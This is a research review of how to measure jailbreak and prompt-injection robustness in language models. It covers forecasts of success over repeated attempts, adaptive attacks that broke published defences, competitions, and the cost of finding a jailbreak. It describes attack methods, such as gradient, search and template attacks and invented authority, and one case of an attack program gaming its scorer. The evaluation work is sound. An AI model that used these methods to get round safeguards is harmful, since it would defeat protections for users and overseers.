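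Feng and colleagues compared SABER with the naive method on the 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes and colleagues had used. They ran three attacks: random text changes, a model trained to add adversarial text to a request, and a reasoning model that rewrites the request. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two automated judges labelled the replies, giving 12 combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve, then used 100 of them, drawn at random, to forecast the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000). SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, and the naive method's was 12.04.

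Five of the 12 forecasts were easy because the true rate was above 98%, so any high guess would have done well. But in the other seven, SABER's mean error was 2.3 points, against 17.2 for the naive method. Its worst miss was 6 points. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for anyone deciding whether to release a model.

The formula also gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate that three of the combinations would reach a 95% success rate after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

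In an earlier study, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that a Beta model forecasts better than a straight line. They tested forecasts on jailbreak prompts, mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. The usual method draws a straight line through the success rates on logarithmic scales and extends it. They object that the points on such a line are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that their precision varies with the number of attempts. Power laws also tend to hold only at large numbers of attempts, which a small test never reaches. Some of the extended lines predicted success rates above 100%.

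They also recommend dividing a limited number of attempts unevenly, by continuing to try the requests that have not yet produced a failure. A request with a 75% chance of producing a failure on each attempt and one with a 25% chance will both usually do so within a few attempts, so measuring the difference between them does little to improve a forecast for 1,000 attempts.

### Rankings that reverse

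Attacks with different values of α improve at different speeds, so the better attack at one attempt can be the worse one later. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the random text changes started behind the trained attack model and had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Under the HarmBench judge, α was 0.37 for the text changes and 0.16 for the trained attack. The fitted parameters imply one-attempt success rates of about 15% and 27%, and the measured rates at 1,000 attempts were 92.6% and 75.2%.

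The order of two models can also reverse as attempts increase, which matters more to a buyer. With the random text changes and the HarmBench judge, Feng and colleagues' fitted parameters imply that Llama-3.1-8B failed on about 5% of requests at one attempt and GPT-4.1-mini on about 15%. After 1,000 attempts, Llama had failed on 97.6% and GPT-4.1-mini on 92.6%. Under the second judge the order did not reverse, but a fourfold difference at one attempt shrank to less than one percentage point after 1,000. Someone who chose between these models by a single-attempt benchmark would have learned almost nothing about how well they resist a persistent attacker.

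Comparisons between published results are even less reliable when the budgets differ. *Comparison requires valid measurement* discusses a case in which one method's figure counted a request as broken if any of 392 attempts succeeded, while the other's came from single attempts. It likens this to comparing two-year survival among treated patients with three-year survival among untreated ones. If a model's replies vary, repeating a jailbreak can raise its success rate, so a higher figure may reflect only a larger number of attempts.

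### How far a forecast can reach

SABER's evidence comes from one benchmark and two models that are well behind those of late 2026. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one, and failed in two. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits partly to an excess of requests that almost never or almost always succeeded.

Requests that can never succeed are particularly hard to account for. A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so its forecast always approaches 100% eventually. If a filter blocks a fifth of the requests whatever the attacker does, the true curve levels off at 80%. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula with such a ceiling, but a hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a chance of zero from one in 100,000. The difference hardly affects a forecast for 1,000 attempts but could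 largely determine one for a million.

The power law is also in dispute. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked small open-weight models with up to 400 harmful prompts each, adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. On one model, the exponent kept rising, from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of a prompt's chance roughly follows a bell curve. Both approaches were used to forecast the share of surviving prompts at 10,000 attempts from the first 100, on two models. Biroli's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from SABER's Beta model were off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other.

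If the exponent rises with N, a forecast that holds it fixed will be too low. That would fit most of SABER's errors, which are also too low, although Feng and colleagues used other models and attacks. The two approaches are hard to tell apart on the smaller of Biroli's models up to a few hundred attempts, so the dispute matters mainly for long extrapolations.

There may be a sharper turn further out. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose

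1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where C and ν are constants and μ is, roughly, the chance of failure on the safest request. If μ is zero, the power law continues. If a strong attack gives even the safest request a 1% chance, the last factor is 0.9 after ten attempts, 0.37 after a hundred and 0.00005 after a thousand. A tester who stopped at ten would see little sign of the collapse to come. Halder and colleagues found this pattern in a small Llama model under attack, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law.

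Biroli doubts that the sharp turn reveals anything about the model. On any finite list of breakable prompts, the hardest one is eventually the only one left unbroken, and a single prompt always follows an exponential. When Biroli repeated the analysis with random subsets of the prompts, the turn came later for larger subsets, as one would expect if the length of the list caused it. Halder and colleagues could still be right about other attacks. Either way, a tester's forecast depends on the hardest requests, and a list of 159 contains few of them.

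Judge errors make all of these curves less certain, because false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. In Biroli's experiment, one automated judge flagged 4.4% of replies and another flagged 0.3% of the same set. When people reviewed a sample without knowing the labels, they agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The forecasts worked about equally well with either judge's labels, so the method seems sound, but the risk it predicts is only as accurate as the labels. Hughes and colleagues' manual review avoided the false alarms, but their runs stopped at the first flagged reply. A request whose flag turned out to be false therefore got no further attempts, and some curves flattened too early.

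Finally, the formulas assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues state that this assumption excludes attackers who learn from one attempt to the next.

### What a perfect score still allows

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If n independent trials produce no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p at about 3 ÷ n. This limit is the value of p at which n trials would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

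A system that never fails in 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. Over ten million similar requests, that would be 30,000 failures. To bring that figure down to 100, a tester would need 300,000 trials without a failure. These estimates assume that the test prompts resemble the later requests, which is seldom true of a benchmark.

A test with no failures is even weaker evidence about repeated attempts. If every request had a 0.3% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, 95% of requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000). Gemini 1.5 Pro had no failures on 159 plain requests, which by the rule of three is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.9%. Altered versions of half of those requests succeeded within 10,000 attempts.

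Counting failures is an inefficient way to study rare ones, since most trials produce no failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead calculates the probability, however small, that a model will give a particular harmful answer to each query about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. It then transforms each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme-value theory, which is also used to study record floods, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should form a straight line when plotted against the score. Extending that line gives an estimate of the worst query's score in a much larger set.

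Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries used data from only 900, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They were less precise than SABER's, but counting failures in 900 queries would usually find none. The method mostly tracked the probability of one specific wording of a harmful answer, which understates the probability of a harmful answer in any wording. It also assumes that users do not adapt and that the mix of queries stays the same.

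### What if the provider limits attempts?

Providers can reply that no real attacker gets a thousand attempts, because a company that runs its own model sees every request and can slow down, block or ban an account that keeps asking for the same forbidden thing. The arithmetic partly supports this. At ten attempts, the three hypothetical systems in the table above have failed on 7%, 9% and 10% of requests, and their failure rates diverge only with more attempts. If the limit on attempts were strict enough, a one-attempt score would be a reasonable guide.

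The limit would have to be low, though. On the Claude and GPT models that Hughes and colleagues tested with text, 53% to 71% of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts had done so within the first 100. A provider would also have to recognise altered versions of a request as attempts at the same goal and link them to one person, who may hold several accounts. Open-weight models have no provider to do this. The experiments didn't measure how soon a provider's monitoring would have stopped an attacker, so how many attempts a determined attacker gets in practice remains uncertain.

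Bans do even less to prevent failures spread over many people. Suppose a thousand people each make one attempt at a randomly chosen request, and the average chance of success is 1%. About ten of them will succeed, and the probability that at least one does is 99.996%. How much the chance varies between requests makes no difference here, because each person faces the average. Feng and colleagues' derivation for this case confirms this. In Jones and colleagues' data, too, the probability of at least one harmful answer across many queries could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

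The one-attempt score is the right measure of this kind of risk if the prompts match what people ask. It is a poor predictor of whether an attacker who keeps trying for one particular answer will get it. Limiting attempts makes that attacker's work harder, but also gives them a reason to learn from each refusal instead of relying on luck.

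## How much do results change when the attacker adapts?

An attacker who merely repeats an attack has the same chance of success each time, while one who learns from each refusal can raise that chance along the way. If p₁ is the chance of success on the first attempt, p₂ the chance on the second after one failure, and so on, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

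If the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p₁), an attacker who only repeats the same attack has about a 1% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If the chance per attempt doubles after every failure, the chance of succeeding within ten attempts is 72%. No real attacker improves that steadily, but any improvement will tend to make a forecast like SABER's too low.

Most adaptive attacks repeat the same four steps, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls propose, score, select and update. The attacker writes candidate inputs, scores the system's replies, keeps the most promising candidates and uses them to write the next batch. The random text changes that Hughes and colleagues used involve only the first two steps, because a failed attempt doesn't influence the next one.

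An adaptive attack works best when the attacker can tell which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. If the attacker learns only that an attempt failed, the search is close to random. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, so that their attack program could build on near misses.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers first learned how much adaptation matters from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can see inside the classifier finds these changes by computing the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the error fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

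According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences. Some designers added a detector for altered images, but attackers found changes that fooled the classifier and the detector at once. Others trained the classifier on altered images prepared in advance, but newly computed changes still fooled it. Training did help when designers computed new attacks against the classifier throughout the process, but it protected only against the types of change used in those attacks.

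On image models, a program using little computation found better attacks than any person could. Text is harder to search, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount and a small rewording can have large, unpredictable effects. Automated attacks on language models are therefore slower and less reliable, and skilled people often find better ones. To test their defences for language models, many designers reuse fixed lists of old attacks or run a generic attack program on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade ago.

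### Twelve defences, attacked again

To show what such tests miss, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to divert an AI system from its user's task by hiding instructions in material it reads. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

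The team used four families of attack and chose the ones most likely to work against each defence. Gradient attacks adapt the method from image research to text. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores its attempts receive. Search attacks use a language model to rewrite the best earlier attempts. The fourth family used human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

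Attack success rates reached about 90% or more against ten of the 12 defences. The search attack beat PIGuard, a filter, in 71% of cases. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could make the model do a different task with just over 80% accuracy. The 12 figures come from different benchmarks, so they should not be used to rank the defences.

The most striking contrast concerns two defences that change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and calendars. Its static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. These figures depend heavily on the model behind the defence, as the results for three of the four models show:

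| Model | Defence | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Prompt Sandwiching | 4% | 99% | 37 |
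| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

The static attack failed every time on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so its zero success rate with Spotlighting can't show whether Spotlighting helps. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% of the time with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting apparently did help on this model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the other models, but a 28-point drop across roughly 80 test cases is more than sampling error would usually produce. Their search results vary a lot from run to run, so someone would have to repeat the experiment to be sure.

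Nasr and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, rather than how much computation that would take. In practice, the search stopped at 800 queries per case, and the median successful attack against Gemini took 13 or 14 queries. A large amount of computation therefore doesn't explain most of these results, though repeated attempts may explain part of them. The team reports no control in which the static attack got as many tries as the search.

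One of their experiments isolates how much it helps an attacker to know the defence. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injected instructions. Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defence, and in 95% when the attacking program was given information about how MELON works.

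Adaptive attack programs also learn to exploit the scoring. One program earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to exclude such cases, but this is rarely practical in larger automated tests.

The results do not mean that every defence fails, because the team left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material. The attack was bound to fail against these systems in most of the selected cases, but they can handle only some kinds of task. Other defences make the agent more resistant but less useful. PIGuard, the filter that held up best, cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

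### Learning or just more tries?

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that comes closer to separating learning from repetition. Each of its 21 scenarios gives a defending model a particular job and lets an attacker control part of the model's input. In one, the defender decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker writes an author's reply to the reviewers. A program checks whether the defender has broken the scenario's rule.

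Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the checker's feedback. The defender began each round with no memory of the previous ones, as if the attacker had opened a new conversation.

In the first round, no attack on Claude or GPT-5.4 succeeded, and 1% of those on Gemini did. Within 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9% for Claude, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. The success rate was still rising at round 15. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3% to 19.0%, so the figures differ between versions. The figures also depend on the checker. A broader rule that looks for forbidden text anywhere in the output raises the total number of successes from 108 to 152.

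Because these are the same battles scored at two points, the difference can't come from a change of prompts. The timing of the successes also suggests that the attackers learned something. Only 3 of the 945 battles ended in round one, but 32 more ended in the next two rounds, or about 16 per round. If the attackers had only been repeating themselves, the number per round could only have fallen, since the easiest cases would have dropped out first.

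In a separate experiment on three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see the history of the battle with attackers that could not, and allowed each 15 attempts. The attackers with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are debatable, because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but even without them, the difference of 11 to 0 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

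The experiment is small. An attacker without a history can see neither the replies nor its own earlier attempts, so it may send much the same opening 15 times. Part of the advantage of having a history could therefore come from avoiding repeats rather than from understanding the refusals. Testing a third group of attackers that can see their own attempts but not the replies would separate these two effects.

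Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful sequences of inputs and replayed them without any adaptation. The replays measure how well a discovered attack works when it is reused unchanged. They don't separate learning from repetition, because learning produced the inputs. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials against the original defender and 12% against the other two models. Transfer between models differed greatly by direction. Sequences found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

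This is a problem for static benchmarks made from old successful attacks. A new model can score well on them because its weaknesses differ from those of the model people originally attacked.

The defender also did better when it remembered earlier rounds. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, it lost 31% of battles with that memory and 57% without it. A provider that can connect one person's attempts across conversations may gain a similar advantage, although the study didn't test this.

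The models' safety ranking varied widely between scenarios. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.13, or 0.21 in the conference abstract. Some of this variation is noise, because each pairing had only five battles per scenario, so Jain and colleagues repeated the largest contrasts with 60 battles per defender. The repeats showed weaknesses in Claude and Gemini that the average over all 21 scenarios hides. Claude revealed a previous user's secret in 50% of battles, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Gemini. When the attacker invented an authoritative source, such as a message with corrected review scores, Gemini gave in 43% of the time, GPT-5.4 once in 60 battles and Claude never.

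### One turn against many

Cisco's May 2026 study of 15 models makes a less clean comparison. Attack success rates were much higher over several turns than in a single turn for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and also for all the Claude models, whose rates rose from below 4% to between 11% and 16%. Rates fell for Amazon's three Nova models: Nova Lite from about 64% to 29%, Nova Micro from 65% to 31%, and Nova 2 Lite from 34% to 8%, the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15.

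The Nova results suggest that something besides the number of turns had changed. An attacker allowed several turns can send the single-turn prompt first and continue only if it fails, so with the same requests and opening messages, more turns could not lower the success rate.

In fact Cisco used different material for the two tests. Each model received 2,006 fixed single-turn prompts, which Cisco's researchers had chosen partly because they tended to succeed. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 separate attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model. If A stands for the single-turn material and B for the multi-turn material, the reported gap has two parts:

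gap = [multi-turn rate on B − single-turn rate on B] + [single-turn rate on B − single-turn rate on A]

Cisco measured only the single-turn rate on A and the multi-turn rate on B, so the difference between them combines the effect of extra turns with the effect of changing the material, and we can't tell how much each contributes. For Nova, the effect of changing the material must be negative and large, unless the multi-turn attackers avoided direct requests that would have worked.

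The units differ too. Conversations contained nearly five attacks on average, and Cisco counted the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations with at least one success. The multi-turn rate would therefore normally be lower than the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

All 15 models were tested on the same two sets of material, so the change in their ranking is real. The cause is less certain, because a model may be better at refusing the kinds of request that are more common in one set. The results also depend on success labels that Cisco, which sells security products, took from its own testing process without rechecking them.

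### What competitions found in 2026

Competitions let many people adapt at once. NIST sees them as a way to measure how well defences withstand real adversaries, who tailor their techniques to particular targets. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for their developers, runs the largest public competitions. Its Hazard Hunt ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and covered 24 models. Gray Swan reports that 0.3% of attempts broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% broke Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

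These rates are per attempt and averaged over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker would probably succeed more often. They also don't show how many of the forbidden goals at least one attacker eventually reached.

Gray Swan's larger totals in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 8.5 million conversations and 147 models, cover all 19 competitions since September 2024. The tracker also lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages from 4,508 participants, without naming the competition. These figures cover 26 models, two more than Hazard Hunt had, so they may not be from that event.

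An earlier Gray Swan competition tested prompt injection against agents, which adds risks because an agent can act on hidden instructions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and that attackers broke all of them. The competition paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and American and British government institutes.

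A low attack success rate per attempt can coexist with almost total failure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition in which about 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on 22 models (3.3%) succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from the collected attacks and measured success rates of nearly 100% against every agent they tested.

Leading models have become harder to break since then. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that in the first competition, in September 2024, some open models from Chinese laboratories were broken within minutes, and models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually within about a day. He says that developers have made their models substantially more robust since. In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, which priced the attacks,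 the safeguards of two of the four models held, which supports his claim for those two. The rates above 90% in *The Attacker Moves Second* therefore show how misleading static tests were for a group of defences from 2025 and before, but they are not estimates for the best-protected models of late 2026.

### Does the score measure the system or the tester?

Adaptive test results depend on the tester's skill, which is an obvious objection to the method. In Nasr and colleagues' study, people and a search program attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded. Three people tried all 29, and the best of them succeeded on only 75%, while the other two did worse than the program, which succeeded on 69%. The same defences could therefore look completely broken or moderately strong, depending on who tested them. The comparison also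 favours the group over the program, because many people worked on each combination while the program had a single run.

Automated attackers differ just as much. In Jain and colleagues' battles, Claude won 16.8% as the attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. GPT-5.4's low rate may not reflect a lack of skill, since models sometimes refuse to write attacks. The choice of attacker also affected how the defenders compared. When Gemini attacked, Gemini as the defender lost 22.9% of battles and GPT-5.4 lost 6.7%, but when GPT-5.4 attacked, both lost 6.7%.

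Only about a quarter of the people in Gray Swan's undated totals (1,179 of 4,508 participants) achieved a break. Kahn also reports Fredrikson's view that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical expertise than attacking chatbots. Fredrikson's company sells this kind of attack testing, but if Fredrikson is right, a falling break rate could partly reflect a shortage of good attackers rather than better safeguards.

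The objection is strongest when the score is low, because a test with no successful attacks shows only that these testers found nothing with this budget. Once someone has broken a defence and a second person has confirmed the result, the first person's skill doesn't matter. Nasr and colleagues accept this asymmetry and write that an empirical evaluation can at most fail to prove a defence broken. Comparisons between systems are more vulnerable to the objection, because they require equally skilled testers who try equally hard on each system. A competition can't guarantee that when participants choose their own targets and compete for prizes.

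One partial solution to the separate problem of reproducibility is to publish the attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) is a public dataset from a contest in which people adapted their prompt injections to several defences. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025), 224 teams made 370,724 submissions. Anyone can rerun these on a new system, but the rerun is a static test. In Jain and colleagues' replays, frozen attacks mostly failed on models other than the one they were written for, which suggests how much a static rerun can miss.

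The other solution is to repeat the procedure with the same attacking model, instructions, number of rounds and checker. The attacks will differ each time, but the success rate may stay similar. Jain and colleagues ran one set of six scenarios in three batches, with Claude as the attacker and 30 battles per defender in each batch. As defenders, Claude lost 6, 8 and 10 battles, GPT-5.4 lost 9, 10 and 9, and Gemini lost 18, 20 and 20. The differences between batches are well within chance, so an adaptive test can give stable results over a short period.

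Over longer periods the models may change. In the scenario with the invented authority, Claude's attacks beat Gemini in 11 of 20 battles in one round of testing and in 47 of 60 in the July round. Chance could account for much of that difference, but so could an unannounced update to either model, and Jain and colleagues had no record of exactly which versions the providers were running. A developer who wants to know whether this year's model resists adaptive attacks better than last year's has to test both against the same attacker at about the same time, while all three models are still available.

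## How can robustness be measured when attacks differ in cost?

Security engineers describe the strength of a lock or a cipher by its work factor, the effort an attacker must spend to break it. Almost any lock can be broken, so it matters whether the effort outweighs what a thief would gain. An attack success rate doesn't measure this effort. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One writes it on the first attempt, and the other refuses nine times and writes it on the tenth. The attack success rate within ten attempts is 100% for both, although the second model took ten times the effort to break.

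Counting attempts would separate these two models, but some attempts take much more computation than others. Sending a ready-made template takes one reply from the target, while a gradient attack may run the target more than a hundred times to choose its next small change.

### Counting operations instead of attempts

To put different attacks on one scale, Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations that each one uses. A language model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs roughly this many operations to process L tokens:

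operations ≈ 2 × N × L

A model with 7 billion parameters therefore uses about 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 TFLOPs, on a reply of 250 tokens.

The study compares three attacks. JailBroken puts the request into a randomly chosen template, so each step requires one reply from the target and one verdict from the judge. PAIR adds a second language model, which rewrites the prompt after each refusal. GCG, a gradient attack, appends a string of tokens to the request and tries 128 changes to it at every step, so it uses far more compute per step than the other two.

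Each attack had up to ten steps per request and stopped at the first success. For several limits between one step and ten, the researchers calculated the share of requests broken and the average number of operations spent per request. A risk-compute curve plots the first number against the second. To compare curves, they read off the computation at which the success rate reaches 50%. These are some of the results on 200 HarmBench requests, with the success rate after ten steps followed by the cost of reaching 50%:

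| Model | Templates (JailBroken) | Rewriting (PAIR) | Gradients (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99%, 8.2 TFLOPs | 99%, 15.5 TFLOPs | 99%, 20.0 TFLOPs |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98%, 13.4 TFLOPs | 97%, 33.9 TFLOPs | 81%, 173.7 TFLOPs |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94%, 22.8 TFLOPs | 97%, 38.9 TFLOPs | 73%, 399.7 TFLOPs |
| Qwen3-4B | 86%, 21.2 TFLOPs | 98%, 31.3 TFLOPs | 36%, never reached 50% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 83%, 24.5 TFLOPs | 75%, 44.8 TFLOPs | 67%, 189.0 TFLOPs |

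After ten steps, template attacks had similar success rates on the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, at 99% and 94%. But reaching a 50% success rate took 8.2 TFLOPs on the smallest model and 22.8 on the largest. The gap was much wider for gradient attacks, which took 20.0 TFLOPs on the smallest model and 399.7 on the largest.

Part of that twentyfold increase comes from the larger model's size. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute, however weak its safeguards are. Some of the increase also seems to come from resistance to attack, because the gradient attack's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%.

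Counting the judge's compute distorts the comparison in the other direction. Ten replies from the smallest model take about 3 TFLOPs at most, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2 TFLOPs. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer without a judge would save that compute, and the gap between the two models under template attacks would be much wider.

### Safer against one attack, weaker against another

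Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, which lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces odd strings of tokens. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why GCG succeeded more often afterward. The same pattern appeared on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, although it shares some prompts with the first.

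An attacker who can choose between methods will use the one that needs the least compute. Templates needed the least compute to reach 50% on both versions of the model, at 21.2 TFLOPs before the safety training and 24.5 after it. By this measure, the training raised the compute an attacker needs by about 16%, a much smaller change than the PAIR and GCG results suggest.

GCG also needs access to the model's parameters. Attackers who lack it can compute the string on a small open model and try it on the real target. Strings made for Qwen2.5 0.5B worked on the larger Qwen3-8B for 15% of requests. The success rate then levelled off, so more of the same computation would probably not have helped.

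Later training can reduce the compute needed to break a model. Tulu 3 is an open model with a published version from each stage of its training. Template attacks needed 52.4 TFLOPs to reach a 50% success rate on the version trained on example answers, but only 25.7 TFLOPs on the finished model.

The study covers models of at most 8 billion parameters, with no filters around them and no attack designed for a particular defence. All the attacks used too little compute to deter anyone in practice. Even the gradient attacks took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. The absolute compute figures are also doubtful, and less reliable than comparisons between models. Ehghaghi and colleagues put the judge's input at about 2,000 tokens. At that length, a single verdict would take 32 TFLOPs, four times the total they report for the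 smallest model under template attacks.

Another weakness is that the judge, a small language model, receives only the latest prompt and reply, so it can't detect when an attack has drifted away from its goal. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR started with a request about downloading pirated files and ended with a request about how to download open-source software, but the judge still marked the answer as a success. Mistakes like this probably make PAIR look more effective than it is.

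### What FAR.AI spent per jailbreak

FAR.AI's test of four leading commercial models measures cost in dollars. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), uses 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. This threshold excludes lucky one-off successes and keeps methods that an attacker can reuse.

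FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. Running them all on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. It tried those that succeeded on at least half on 24 more, and those that passed that round on all 72.

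| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average spending per jailbreak, random search | Modelled cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |
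| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every domain |

The average is simply FAR.AI's spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures imply a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one:

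cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose that an attempt costs 5 cents and that one combination in 50 is a universal jailbreak. Confirming a combination takes 103 attempts at the precision Timm and colleagues chose, so an attacker who fully tested each one would expect to spend 50 × 103 × $0.05, or about $258. The attacker could spend less by trying each combination on eight requests first and continuing only with the promising ones. If a tenth of them look promising, the average falls to 17.5 attempts per combination and the expected cost to about $44. The cost is higher when the successful combinations are variations on one trick, because they give the attacker fewer independent chances than different tricks would.

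Both methods ranked Grok below Gemini and Gemini below the other two, and this order stayed the same under every change that Timm and colleagues made to the model's settings. But the methods can disagree about individual domains. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by average spending, at $24, but the most expensive of its four breakable domains in the model, at $206.

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, also overstates the evidence by describing $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 with either random or expert-chosen combinations, and their definition of a universal jailbreak requires success in only one domain.

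### What the expert added

The counts in the table understate the value of expertise, because the expert's pool was half the size of the random one. On Grok, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. On either model, someone with the expert's list would need to try only one or two combinations on average to find one that works in some domain.

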